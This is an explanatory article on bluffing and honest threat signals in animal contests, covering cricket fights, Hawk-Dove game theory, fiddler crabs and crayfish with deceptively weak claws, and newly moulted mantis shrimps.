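# Bluffing and honest signalling of resolve in animal contests

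## What do animals communicate in a contest, and what counts as a bluff?

An animal contest is a dispute between two animals over something only one can have, such as a burrow, a mate or a piece of food. Many contests never become fights. The rivals posture, call, spread their weapons or push against each other until one leaves, and the outcome depends partly on how each interprets the other's display. Biologists have argued since the 1970s over how far an animal can rely on its rival's displays, because some are misleading. A weak animal may threaten as if it were strong, or an animal may threaten to attack when it will run if challenged.

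Male field crickets illustrate the ordinary course of a contest well because they fight in a nearly fixed order. They often fight over a burrow, which shelters its owner from predators and helps him attract females. Stevenson and Rillich (2012) describe the sequence in *The Decision to Fight or Flee*. Two males meet, touch antennae and begin to fence with them. If neither leaves, one spreads his mandibles (the biting jaws), and the other may do the same. They then lock jaws and push. At the last level they grapple, repeatedly breaking apart and closing again to bite other parts of the body. These bouts can last over a minute and cause serious injury. Either cricket can end the contest at any level by retreating. The winner typically sings a rivalry song and jerks his body, while the loser avoids other males for hours. Staged fights between males of nearly equal weight follow the sequence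 typical of fights in the field, according to *Releasing stimuli and aggression in crickets*.

Many contests end well before the last level of escalation. Kareklas, Kunc and Arnott (2022), in *Complex strategies*, staged 120 contests between male Siamese fighting fish. The fish usually displayed head-on with gill covers extended, then side-on with fins spread, and the fish under study attacked in only 36 of the contests. In *Allometry and Fighting Behaviour of a Dimorphic Stag Beetle Cyclommatus mniszechi*, 14 of 55 contests between size-matched males reached the most aggressive stage, a "tussle", and the observers saw no injuries. These laboratory figures are weak evidence of rates in the wild, but in both studies animals with working weapons settled most disputes without using them fully.

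### Ability, value and resolve

Fighting ability, also called resource-holding potential, is an animal's physical ability to win an unrestrained fight (O'Connor et al., 2015). Size, weapons and physiological state all contribute to it. The value of the resource is what winning is worth to a particular animal, and it can differ between the two rivals. For example, an owner that has already built a nest on a territory stands to lose more than a newcomer does. Resolve is how far an animal is willing to escalate before it gives up. Biologists usually call it aggressive motivation or intent.

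Resolve can change while the body stays the same, as when an animal gains something to defend. A cricket that has just lost a fight is normally submissive, but Stevenson and Rillich report that beaten males became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter, and frequently defeated an aggressive intruder. The change first became significant after two minutes in the shelter, peaked at about fifteen, and declined within fifteen minutes of the shelter's removal.

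Ability and resolve tend to occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. Kareklas and colleagues measured motivation separately from fighting behaviour by startling a fish in mid-contest and timing its recovery. Fish were more motivated when they were defending a nest or had a size advantage. Some authors combine the two concepts. Stevenson and Rillich, for example, count experiences that raise motivation as part of resource-holding potential. The distinction matters here because an animal can mislead its rival about either.

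### Honest signals and bluffs

A threat display is a posture, movement, colour or sound that makes an opponent more likely to retreat. The animal that gives the display is the sender, and the one that responds is the receiver. A signal is honest if the receiver can correctly infer the sender's fighting ability or resolve from it. A bluff is a threat display by an animal that is weaker or less resolved than the display usually indicates.

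Defining a bluff does not require a theory of animal minds. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, calls a signal deceptive when the receiver's response benefits the sender but would have benefited the receiver only if the sender had been in a different state. A weak animal's display meets this definition if it makes a rival retreat when retreating would have made sense only against a strong opponent. The word "usually" in the definition of a bluff matters because if weak and strong animals gave a display equally often, it would indicate nothing about strength, and a weak animal giving it would not be bluffing about strength.

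Some bluffs misrepresent ability. In the standard case, a male fiddler crab loses a claw and regrows a lighter, weaker one that still looks like a weapon. Experimenters can also create a false impression of ability. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web vibrate it early on, which reveals any difference in mass. The smaller spider then retreats. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalls that gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back could turn it into a winner, though the weight presumably added nothing to its strength.

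Other bluffs misrepresent resolve. A male cricket with good jaws who spreads them but would leave at the first push exaggerates only his willingness to fight. However, an animal that threatens and then flees was not necessarily bluffing. According to Stevenson and Rillich, crickets keep fighting until the opponent's accumulated actions pass some threshold, so a male may threaten in earnest and then give up because his opponent hit harder than expected. To establish that an animal bluffed about its resolve, an observer needs to know that, when it displayed, it was less willing to fight than others giving the same display.

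A single display can misrepresent both ability and resolve. Hurd's example is an arthropod that has just moulted and whose new shell has not yet hardened. It waves its large claw as a threat, although the claw is effectively useless and a counterattack could damage it. The display misrepresents ability because an animal that waves a claw can normally use it. It also misrepresents resolve if the animal would flee when challenged, where a hard-shelled one would stand and fight. The soft claw is very likely the reason for the low resolve, but the receiver could be wrong about either. A test of the claw's strength would reveal an error about ability, and a record of what the animal does under attack would reveal an error about resolve.

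### The Hawk-Dove game

Biologists had to explain why animals with dangerous weapons hold back in fights before they could ask why animals believe threats. Many male snakes wrestle their rivals without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) argued in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that restraint must also benefit the individual that shows it, because selection between whole groups is effective only in rather special circumstances.

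Maynard Smith and Price tested the idea by simulating 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles, with 60 points for a win and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. In a population of Hawks, which always attack with full force, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points. A "Mouse", which runs from any dangerous attack, averaged +19.5 against the same Hawks, partly because the simulation rewarded short contests, so a population of Hawks could not last. A population of "Retaliators", which hold back unless attacked and then hit back, could last, because once nearly everyone behaved that way, none of the other four styles did better. They called this an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that, once common, no rare alternative can outcompete. Whether a strategy is stable depends on which alternatives the modeller includes, and a population may have more than one stable state. Gale and Eaves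 soon found another in the same set of strategies, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but back down when the opponent attacks in return.

The textbook version has only two strategies, Hawk and Dove. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) includes its payoff table. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Both belong to the same species, and the payoffs are changes in the number of offspring. In an example from *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Carr, 2025), the resource is worth 2 and an injury is worth −10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, which averages −4. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the resource, which averages 1.

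| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | (2 − 10) / 2 = −4 | 2 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

Neither strategy is stable alone. Among Doves, who earn 1 each, a single Hawk earns 2, so Hawks increase. Among Hawks, who earn −4 each, a single Dove earns 0, so Doves increase. The two do equally well when 20% of the population plays Hawk:

- Hawk: 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8
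- Dove: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

If the share of Hawks rises to 30%, a Hawk earns 0.2 and a Dove 0.7, so the share falls. At 10%, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.9, so the share rises. In general, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here 2/10, or 20%. If the prize is worth more than the loss from injury, everyone escalates.

The 20% can arise because one animal in five always plays Hawk, or because every animal plays Hawk in a fifth of its contests. Maynard Smith and Parker give a formal test for the second case. Strategy I is stable if, for any alternative J, I earns more than J against opponents playing I, or the two earn the same against I but I earns more than J against opponents playing J. Every strategy earns exactly 0.8 against the 20% mixture, so the second condition determines whether the mixture is stable. If J plays Hawk with probability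 *q*, the 20% strategy earns 5 × (0.2 − *q*)² more than J does against opponents playing J. This difference is positive for every *q* except 0.2, so no rare alternative can spread.

The animals earn an average of 0.8 in the stable mixture. They would earn 1 if all played Dove, but Hawks can invade an all-Dove population. Only 4% of contests pit Hawk against Hawk, so serious fighting is rare even though no animal holds back for the good of the species.

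The animals do not need to calculate any of this. Game theory began as an account of rational people, but in the biological version, as Maynard Smith later put it, "natural selection replaces reason". Animals that follow a more successful rule leave more offspring, so the rule becomes common.

### How bluffing can spread

Bluffing is impossible in the two-strategy game because the rivals are equally strong and neither learns anything about the other before choosing. Maynard Smith and Parker then modelled contests between animals of different sizes. If each animal can judge accurately which of them is larger, and size predicts who would win, the stable rule is usually for the larger to escalate and the smaller to retreat, so an animal benefits from looking large.

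In the model, a rare mutant grows a mane that makes it look one size class bigger than it is. A mutant that still behaves according to its real size is called a "pessimistic" bluffer. It never ends up in an escalated fight, because whenever it is willing to escalate, its opponent backs off. It always spreads if the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. An "optimistic" bluffer behaves as though it were as big as it looks, and sometimes gets into fights it is bound to lose. It still spreads whenever more than a third of contests are between animals of equal size. When no contests are between equals, it spreads if the harm from injury is more than about 2.4 times the value of the prize, because opponents that mistake it for an equal then seldom escalate.

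Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, reached a similar result with a fuller model, in which males display at a distance, then make low-level contact, then fight. A male with body size *B* and a false signal of size *S* looks like a fighter of strength (1 + *S*) × *B* but fights with strength *B*. Outside contests, the best signal size is zero, and any departure from it reduces the number of offspring. The false signal still evolved to an exaggerated size under a wide range of conditions, even though the males in the model have no intentions. This result depends heavily on the assumption that rivals see body and signal only in combination, so they cannot disregard the signal without also losing useful information about real size. That assumption fits raised fur or a deepened voice better than it fits a threat that a rival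 can ignore.

Learning could produce bluffs within an animal's lifetime. If a rival leaves after a threat, the animal may threaten more readily next time without any idea of what the rival believed. Male crickets behave somewhat similarly, becoming more aggressive in their next encounter after an opponent retreats before any physical contact. The effect lasts less than twenty minutes, and Stevenson and Rillich do not think it necessarily involves learning and memory.

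Although bluffing spreads easily, Maynard Smith and Parker expected receivers to evolve the ability to tell real size from apparent size, which would limit the exaggeration before animals became "all mane and nobody". But this ability is not always an advantage. An animal that recognises a maned rival as merely its equal will sometimes stand its ground, and the rival, which judges by appearances, will then fight. When animals mistake unequal rivals for equals as often as they mistake equals for unequals, the ability to detect bluffs spreads only if the harm from injury is less than twice the value of the prize. Where fights are more dangerous than that, a population can go on deferring to manes even though its members could in principle detect the bluff.

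Displays of resolve raise the same difficulty. The best response to a true Hawk is to leave at once, so an animal gains by simulating uncontrollable rage, as Maynard Smith and Price noted. If most animals do this while actually fighting with restraint, selection favours individuals that partly discount the rage and call the bluff. Honest signalling also seems to put an animal at a disadvantage. A weak animal that signals its weakness encourages its opponent to continue, Hurd points out, and one that reveals exactly how far it will go can be beaten every time by an opponent that goes slightly further.

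Yet crickets still spread their mandibles, and other crickets still leave in response. If a threat works, and an animal that could not or would not back it up can make it just as easily, why doesn't every animal make it? And if every animal did, why would any rival take notice?

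## How do fiddler crabs and crayfish bluff with weak claws?

A male fiddler crab has one small claw for feeding and one enormous claw, which he waves to attract females and uses to fight other males over burrows. The large claw can be up to 40% of his body mass, according to Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same length. The new claw is weaker, but other crabs apparently cannot see that. A regrown claw often lacks the teeth found in the gape of an original, so biologists can pick out the weak males on a mudflat and watch how rivals treat them.

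Most of this research concerns four species that the original papers place in the genus *Uca*. Taxonomists have since divided that genus, moving *annulipes*, *mjoebergi* and *lactea* to *Austruca* and *vomeris* to *Gelasimus*. This section uses the older names to match the papers.

### Losing a claw and growing another

Crabs shed the claw themselves, usually during a predator's attack, an escalated fight or a moult that goes wrong. The claw's colour may make losses more common. *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* (2025), which describes work with a robotic crab, concludes that a colourful claw draws attacks that might otherwise hit the body and kill the crab. A lizard's bright tail draws attacks away from its body in much the same way.

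The replacement claw takes several moults to reach full size. Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait*, made captive males of a South American species, *Leptuca uruguayensis*, shed the large claw and measured what grew back. After one moult the new claw was small, roughly in proportion to the body, whereas an original claw grows faster than the body does. They also made 12 small males on a mudflat shed the claw, fenced each one in around his burrow, and measured them five months later, after enough time for several moults. These males' claws were much larger for their bodies than newly regrown ones, though still slighter than the average claw in the population.

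Energy seems to limit claw regrowth. Captive juveniles that had shed a claw grew less at the next moult than intact juveniles, and adults that had shed one shrank. A large male also has more claw to replace and fewer moults left to do it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore expected large males to have the flimsiest claws, but in the population they sampled, robustness did not change with body size.

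Claw loss is more common among large males, which are generally older. Reaney and colleagues found regrown claws on 3.9% of small male *Uca mjoebergi* and 10.7% of large ones. Males with regrown claws therefore tend to be bigger than males with original claws, which complicates any comparison between the two.

Regrown claws differ from originals more sharply in some species than in others. In *Uca annulipes*, a regrown claw stays distinct from an original even after repeated moults. In *L. uruguayensis*, Ribeiro and colleagues examined 216 full-sized claws and found a continuous range from robust to slender, with no statistical break between types. An observer who sorted those crabs by eye into "original" and "regrown" would misclassify some.

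### Why the new claw is weaker

Bywater, Seebacher and Wilson (2015), in *Building a dishonest signal*, investigated why some claws are weak in the fiddler crab *Uca vomeris*. They collected 104 males from two mudflats in Queensland, 29 of them with regrown claws, and measured how hard each crab pinched a metal plate. Regrown and original claws did not differ reliably in overall size, but the regrown ones were clearly weaker.

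A regrown claw is weaker partly because it has less muscle than an original claw of the same length. The muscle that closes the claw sits in the broad base, or palm, and a regrown claw has a smaller palm and longer fingers. The shell hides the muscle, so a rival that judges the claw by its length cannot see that there is less of it.

The longer fingers also give the muscle poorer leverage. Only one finger of the claw moves. The muscle pulls on it close to the hinge, and the force that reaches the tip depends on the finger's proportions:

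closing force at the tip = muscle force × (height of the finger at the hinge ÷ length of the finger)

Suppose the movable finger is 3 mm high at the hinge and 12 mm long. A quarter of the muscle's force then reaches the tip. If the finger is 15 mm long, only a fifth does, so the same muscle closes the claw with 20% less force. In *U. mjoebergi*, Reaney and colleagues measured an average finger length of 13.5 mm in regrown claws and 11.1 mm in originals. Regrown claws still had longer fingers after they adjusted for total claw length.

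Regrown claws were also weaker than original claws with the same mass of muscle. Poor leverage must explain some of this, but Bywater and colleagues suspected that the muscle contributed too. In another 23 males, they measured the activity of three enzymes that muscle cells use to release energy and found no difference between the two kinds of claw. They suggest that the fibres in a regrown claw may attach at a different angle or have a poorer nerve supply, but they tested neither explanation.

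Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, confirmed that *U. mjoebergi* crabs with regrown claws pinch less hard than crabs with original claws of the same length. They also measured how well a male could resist being dragged from a burrow, since many fights take place inside one. They let each crab walk into a plastic tube lined with mesh, then pulled it out backwards by a cotton thread glued to its shell. Males with regrown claws held on as well as those with original claws.

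Lailvaux and colleagues nevertheless call the regrown claw a dishonest signal of both abilities. Among males with original claws, a longer claw predicted a stronger pinch and a firmer hold, even after correcting for body size. Among males with regrown claws, neither relationship was statistically significant. This is weak support, because a relationship can be significant in one group and not in another even when it differs little between them. There is good evidence that a regrown claw overstates a male's pinch, but only weak evidence that it overstates his hold on a burrow.

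### How rivals and females respond

In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000) said they believed the regrown claw of *U. annulipes* was the first known dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight rivals. A regrown claw weighs less than an original claw of the same length, is a less effective weapon, and takes less effort to signal with. Lailvaux and colleagues, describing that work, report that males with regrown claws could still deter rivals with original claws from starting a fight. Bywater and colleagues put the frequency of such males at 10% to 45% across fiddler crab populations.

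Regrown claws were less common among the *U. mjoebergi* that Reaney and colleagues studied near Darwin, in northern Australia. They caught every male in 25 randomly placed one-metre squares and found that 20 of 269, or 7.4%, had regrown claws. They then tested whether wandering males target burrow owners with regrown claws. Over half an hour, wanderers aggressively approached 28 of 77 owners with regrown claws and 27 of 86 with original claws. The difference was not significant after allowing for body size, which is the main evidence that males cannot recognise a regrown claw by sight.

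Males with regrown claws nevertheless behaved differently. Reaney and colleagues took 44 pairs of size-matched males from their burrows, one with an original claw and one with a regrown claw in each pair, and released them at least a metre away. Thirty of the males with original claws got a new burrow by evicting another male, compared with 18 of the males with regrown claws. The other 26 males with regrown claws evicted a female or moved into an empty burrow. Both groups searched for about as long and walked about as far, so avoiding fights with males did not measurably delay the males with regrown claws.

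Keeping a burrow was harder for males with regrown claws. Reaney and colleagues checked 27 other size-matched pairs every hour until one of the two males had lost or left his burrow. In 20 pairs, the male with the regrown claw was the first to do so. Wanderers did not single these males out, so the males probably lost more of the challenges they received.

Lailvaux and colleagues found the same weakness in fights between burrow owners and wanderers:

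| Burrow owner's claw | Wanderer's claw | Fights won by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Owners usually win whatever their claws are like, but those with regrown claws lost much of that advantage. Lailvaux and colleagues detected no disadvantage for wanderers with regrown claws. They attribute the difference to wanderers being able to choose their opponents. A wanderer can look over the owners and challenge one whose claw is no bigger than his own. If the wanderer's claw is regrown, he may well have the larger body, because claw size is much less closely tied to body size in such males. An owner has to face any male that challenges him, including those he would otherwise avoid.

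Females were no better than males at spotting a regrown claw. Reaney and colleagues tethered a female midway between two size-matched males. Males with regrown claws and males with original claws waved at her about equally often and for about as long. Females moving freely approached males with regrown claws more often, visiting 11 of 77, compared with 3 of 86 males with original claws. Yet none of the males in the 33 matings the team observed had a regrown claw.

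Reaney and colleagues put this down to the burrow. Females first respond to the claw and the waving, then inspect the burrow before they mate, and a male who avoids fights and loses territories may end up with a poor one. This explanation fits what is known about female choice, but they did not measure burrow quality. The mating result is also uncertain, because only 7.4% of males had regrown claws. Random mating would produce only two or three matings by such males in 33, and none about 8% of the time. In *L. uruguayensis*, Ribeiro and colleagues found a disadvantage only at high densities, where the males that mated had more robust claws than expected for their size.

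Wilde, Darden and colleagues (2025), in *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate*, used a robotic crab to vary a rival's claw size while keeping his body size the same. They put the 3D-printed crab, which had a motorised claw, beside the burrows of wild male *Afruca tangeri* in Portugal. The claw was either 5 cm long, about average for the species, or 7 cm, the longest on record at the site. The robot stood still for five minutes, waved at one speed, stood still again and then waved at another speed. During trial runs, real males treated the robot as enough of a rival to attack it.

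The 58 males analysed were less likely to go down their burrows while the robot was waving, especially if its claw was small, and those that did go down stayed longer when the claw was large. Wilde and colleagues suggest that waving may indicate a nearby female, and that a male has less to gain from staying out to court her beside a large-clawed competitor. They also suggest that he may be hiding from a male that looks dangerous. If so, a claw's length is enough to intimidate a rival even without muscle behind it. Both printed claws had the same shape, however, so the experiment did not test whether crabs can tell a regrown claw from an original.

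### What happens when the crabs fight

Muramatsu and Koga (2016), in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, give the fullest account of how males use regrown claws and how opponents respond. In August and September 2011 they watched about 20 square metres of mudflat at the mouth of the Waka River in Japan, filmed fights between male *Uca lactea*, then caught and measured the fighters. They recorded 138 fights among 139 males, 29 of which had regrown claws. The study was observational, so they controlled neither the claws nor the pairings. They also did not record the data blind, and knowing which claws were regrown could have influenced how they interpreted the fights.

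A fight has up to three stages. At the contact stage, the claws touch or shove without gripping, with little risk of injury. At the interlock stage, the claws cross, at least one male pinches the other's claw, and both push hard enough to make the claws squeak. At the fling stage, one male lifts his opponent off the mud or flips him over. The table shows the stage at which fights ended, excluding repeat meetings between the same two crabs and fights with no clear result.

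| Last stage reached | Both claws original (73 fights) | One claw regrown (36 fights) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | 36 | 22 |
| Interlock | 20 | 12 |
| Fling | 17 | 2 |

Once two males with original claws had gripped each other, nearly half of their fights went on to a fling. When one male had a regrown claw, only two of 14 did. Muramatsu and Koga conclude that males with regrown claws bluff at first and surrender when the fight turns serious. In one video, a burrow owner whose regrown claw was 4.5 mm longer than his opponent's tried to shake his claw free as soon as the other male pinched it, then gave up the burrow. However, the overall difference between the two kinds of fight falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.068).

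Muramatsu and Koga also report that opponents did not single out males with regrown claws. Among 122 fights between different pairs, 79 were between two males with original claws, 42 were mixed and one was between two males with regrown claws. Random pairing would give 76.4, 40.3 and 5.3, and chance could explain the difference. But they calculated these expected numbers from the males they had seen fighting. If opponents targeted males with regrown claws, those males would be overrepresented among the fighters, which would raise the expected number of mixed fights along with the observed number. Reaney and colleagues' counts of approaches at marked burrows are better evidence on this point.

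### Choosing an opponent

A male with a regrown claw should do best against smaller males, who may leave before testing it. In the 42 mixed fights, the male with the regrown claw was larger on average, with a body 13.5 mm wide against 13.0 mm and a claw 20.9 mm long against 19.4 mm. Muramatsu and Koga take this as a sign that such males choose smaller opponents. But males with regrown claws were larger by about the same margin across the whole sample, so they would usually have been the larger fighter even in random pairings.

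About half of male fiddler crabs carry the large claw on the right, and the rest carry it on the left. Two males with claws on the same side can grip each other tightly, much as two people shake hands more easily when both offer the right hand. Males with claws on opposite sides find this harder, so a weak claw is more exposed in a fight with a same-handed opponent.

When both males had original claws, 50 of 79 fights (63%) were between same-handed opponents, compared with 17 of 43 (40%) when at least one claw was regrown. Muramatsu and Koga infer that males with weak claws avoid a tight grip and that males with strong claws seek one, because a tight grip makes a bluffer give up sooner. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the fights between original claws, since 17 of 43 is not far from an even split.

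If a tight grip exposes a weak claw, males with regrown claws should lose more often to same-handed opponents. Muramatsu and Koga looked for this effect, but adding handedness did not improve their best model of who won. They suggest that the males' choice of opponents may have hidden it, since a male who enters same-handed fights only when he expects to win will not often lose them. That is possible, but there is still no direct evidence that the tactic works.

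### Standing up to a longer claw

Males with regrown claws won 15 of the 36 mixed fights with a clear result, or 41.7%. They did much better when they had the longer claw:

| Longer claw | Original claw won | Regrown claw won |
|---|---|---|
| On the male with the original claw | 12 | 2 |
| On the male with the regrown claw | 9 | 13 |

Males with a regrown claw usually beat males with a shorter original claw, but not reliably. The male with the original claw won nine of these 22 fights (41%). In the other 72 fights for which both claw lengths are known, all but one of them between males with original claws, the male with the shorter claw won 16 (22%).

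Muramatsu and Koga fitted a statistical model to the results, which gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage of a regrown claw. With claws of equal length, a male with a regrown claw had about a 29% chance of beating a male with an original one. Claws average about 20 mm, and his had to be 2.1 mm longer than his opponent's to give him an even chance. If it was 4 mm longer, his chance rose to 68.5%. Males with longer regrown claws were therefore more likely to win, either because the length intimidated opponents or because longer regrown claws belonged to larger crabs.

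The most lopsided upset was between two left-handed burrow owners. One had an original claw 17.2 mm long, and the other had a regrown claw 24.6 mm long, which was 43% longer. The male with the regrown claw fled just before the claws locked.

Muramatsu and Koga call this persistence by males with original claws a counter-bluff. On their account, these males cannot identify a regrown claw but behave as though any opponent might have one, so they stay in fights they would otherwise abandon. That would make sense in a population where about a fifth of the fighters had weak claws, because a male who always retreated from a longer claw would sometimes give up a burrow to an opponent he could have beaten.

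The same results could arise without any special tactic. Suppose males with original claws treat every longer-clawed opponent alike and stay for the first few moments of a fight. Opponents with strong original claws would press on and usually win, while some with weak regrown claws would give up. The males would then beat opponents with longer regrown claws more often than those with longer original ones. To show that males persist because bluffers are common, researchers would have to compare them with males from a population where regrown claws are rare. Males from the population with more bluffers should hold out longer against opponents of the same size.

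Whichever explanation is right, an opponent that feels the grip during a fight no longer has to judge the claw by its length. A male with a regrown claw therefore does best when rivals leave after seeing only the display, and the bluff becomes less useful as more rivals are willing to make contact.

### Crayfish with unreliable original claws

Slender crayfish, *Cherax dispar*, misrepresent their strength without first losing a claw. Males of this Australian species assess each other by rubbing and tapping their claws, and the one with smaller claws usually backs away, according to Live Science's *Crayfish Fake Out Attackers With Large, Weak Claws*. Yet large claws are a poor guide to strength. The main study is *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish*, by Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007). Susan Milius, reporting on it for *Science News*, writes that the biggest claws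 did not necessarily deliver the strongest pinch.

Strength does matter if the crayfish fight. *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ*, a later paper on the same species, summarises the results of Wilson and colleagues. Most disputes ended before a fight, only males with closely matched claws fought, and those with stronger claws won. A male with large, weak claws therefore mainly fights opponents whose claws are as large as his own. Smaller males might beat him, but they seldom stay to fight.

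A crayfish's armour hides its claw muscle, as a crab's does. *Social control of unreliable signals of strength* (Walter, Van Uitregt and Wilson, 2011) points out that this makes it hard for a competitor to judge strength by eye. Rubbing and tapping evidently do not solve the problem, since males still retreat from claws that are weaker than they look.

Male crayfish with claws of the same size vary a good deal in strength, but they include no separate class of cheats comparable to the crabs with regrown claws. A male whose claws are weaker than usual for their size bluffs when he displays them, while one with unusually strong claws leads his rival to underestimate him. This makes it harder to call the signal dishonest than it is for the crabs. If the link between claw size and strength were loose only by accident, the signal would be noisy but not exaggerated. Lailvaux and colleagues, discussing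 the study by Wilson and colleagues, instead favour the view that males exaggerate their strength by putting energy into larger claws rather than better muscle. They note that claw size does indicate strength in females of the same species, so the loose link in males is not an unavoidable result of how crayfish grow.

### Can a crab bluff with a claw it did not choose?

A bluff requires no intent. A male fiddler crab bluffs when he raises a weak claw at a rival, even though he did not decide to grow it and may not be able to tell that anything is wrong with it.

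It is unclear whether the regrown claw is long *because* length fools rivals. Regrowth restores the claw's length more fully than its strength, and if males with long, weak claws kept more burrows than males with short, strong ones, selection could have favoured this pattern of regrowth. But females also prefer large claws. Bywater and colleagues think that female choice may have shaped the regrown claw of *U. vomeris*, although they say their study cannot settle the question. If so, males would grow long claws mainly to attract mates, and the effect on rivals would be a by-product. Reaney and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that a male who lacks the resources to grow an exact replacement grows the best claw he can.

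McLain and Pratt (2011) found in *Body and Claw Size At Autotomy Affect the Morphology of Regenerated Claws* that male sand fiddler crabs whose original claws were large for their bodies grew relatively large replacements. The length of a regrown claw may therefore still carry some information about its owner's quality, although it overstates how hard he can pinch.

A male with a weak claw looks stronger than he is, however he behaves. He could fight as before, avoid fights, or threaten readily and leave when challenged. Only the last would misrepresent his resolve as well as his ability. The males that Reaney and colleagues released mostly avoided fights with other males, which reduces the risk that their weakness is exposed but is not itself a bluff.

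Muramatsu and Koga make a stronger claim about *U. lactea*, that males with regrown claws pretend to be aggressive and then surrender. Their records are better evidence of early surrender than of pretence, because they analysed fights that had already reached physical contact and did not compare how readily males with original and regrown claws threatened beforehand. A male that was not bluffing and let go when the pinch hurt would leave much the same record. The male with the 24.6 mm claw fled before his opponent had gripped him, which is some evidence against that explanation, but from only one crab.

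The tactics may also differ between species or seasons. Muramatsu and Koga cite a 2012 study by Callander and colleagues in which male *U. annulipes* with the same kind of misleading regrown claw fought harder than other males during the mating period, rather than surrendering early. They apparently did so to make up for the weaker claw.

Muramatsu and Koga believe that a male changes his tactics after he loses and regrows his claw. However, they compared different males, and those with regrown claws may have differed from the start, since losing a claw in a fight could be a sign of poor judgement or unusual aggression. Watching the same males before and after the loss would separate the effect of the claw from the effect of the male's character. The change in tactics should also last, because the regrown claw of a species such as *U. annulipes* stays weak, whereas a newly moulted mantis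 shrimp only has to hold off rivals until its armour hardens.

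## When do newly moulted mantis shrimps bluff, and does it work?

Mantis shrimps are marine crustaceans with a pair of large striking limbs that fold like the forelegs of a praying mantis. Some species spear their prey, while others, known as smashers, have a hard club on each limb for breaking open crabs and snails. A smasher can disable or kill a member of its own species with a single blow. For a few days after each moult, however, its new shell is too soft for fighting, and it relies on threats more than at any other time.

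Much of the research is on *Neogonodactylus bredini*, a species about two inches long that lives in Caribbean coral rubble. Older papers call it *Gonodactylus bredini*.

### Cavities and the meral spread

Smashers live in ready-made holes in coral and rock, where they hide from predators, eat, mate and guard their eggs. They cannot easily enlarge a hole, so they need a bigger one as they grow, and big holes are scarcer than small ones. Most suitable holes already have an occupant. The occupant has an advantage because it can strike from inside with most of its body protected. *Multimodal signals* (Franklin, Marshall and Lewis, 2016) reports that residents won 26 of 31 staged contests between animals of similar length.

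The main threat display is the meral spread, named after the merus, a long segment of the striking limb. *Deception in Stomatopods*, a page on A. Sunjian's mantis shrimp website, describes how the animal raises the front of its body and spreads its antennae and limbs. This makes it look larger and exposes a coloured patch on each merus, the meral spot. Mantis shrimps that display are usually ready to fight. For example, females guarding eggs display more often than other females and defend their cavities more aggressively.

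### Why a soft shell prevents fighting

A crustacean's shell does not grow, so the animal has to shed it and expand before the new one hardens. Its muscles attach to the inside of the shell, so they have nothing firm to pull against while it is soft. Stiffness matters especially to a smasher because its muscles load the limb like a spring before each blow. A newly moulted animal that struck anyway would badly damage its own limbs. It also cannot withstand a blow, because its armour is still soft.

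Leaving the cavity is dangerous too. Reaka (1976), in *Lunar and Tidal Periodicity of Molting and Reproduction in Stomatopod Crustacea*, notes that a moulting mantis shrimp may be killed by another mantis shrimp, or lose its cavity and be exposed to fish. Moulting animals usually stay out of sight, behave submissively and seal the entrance. Threats become useful if an intruder finds the cavity anyway.

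### The first experiment

Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell reported the bluff in *Science* in 1983, and Mykietiak (2010) summarises their experiment in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. Steger and Caldwell let a resident settle into the only cavity in a 30 cm arena, then introduced a hard-shelled intruder. Some residents had just moulted, and others were between moults and fully armoured. The newly moulted residents gave the meral spread in 15 of 17 trials (88%), while the armoured residents gave it in only 4 of 19 (21%) and tended to attack instead. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

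Whenever an intruder called the bluff, the newly moulted resident fled. The residents had therefore misrepresented both their ability and their resolve, like the soft-clawed arthropod in Hurd's example. Every mantis shrimp moults, so the soft residents were ordinary animals, whereas crabs that lose a claw may be an unusual type.

Soft residents displayed four times as often as hard ones, but whether a display is a sign of weakness also depends on how common soft residents are. They stay soft for four to ten days, according to Mykietiak, and Reaka recorded intervals of several months between moults in some females of a related species. If a mantis shrimp moults every 90 days and is soft for seven of them, about 78 of every 1,000 residents would be soft at any time. At the rates in the experiment, 69 of those 78 would display when challenged, and so would 194 of the 922 hard residents.

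On these figures, 26% of displays would come from soft animals, although only 8% of residents are soft. A display would therefore give an intruder some reason to suspect a bluff. But the intruder would still face a hard-shelled animal about three times out of four, and wrongly assuming a bluff could be fatal. The calculation is only illustrative, because the display rates come from 36 laboratory trials. It shows how a threat can remain worth heeding even though weak animals make it more readily than strong ones.

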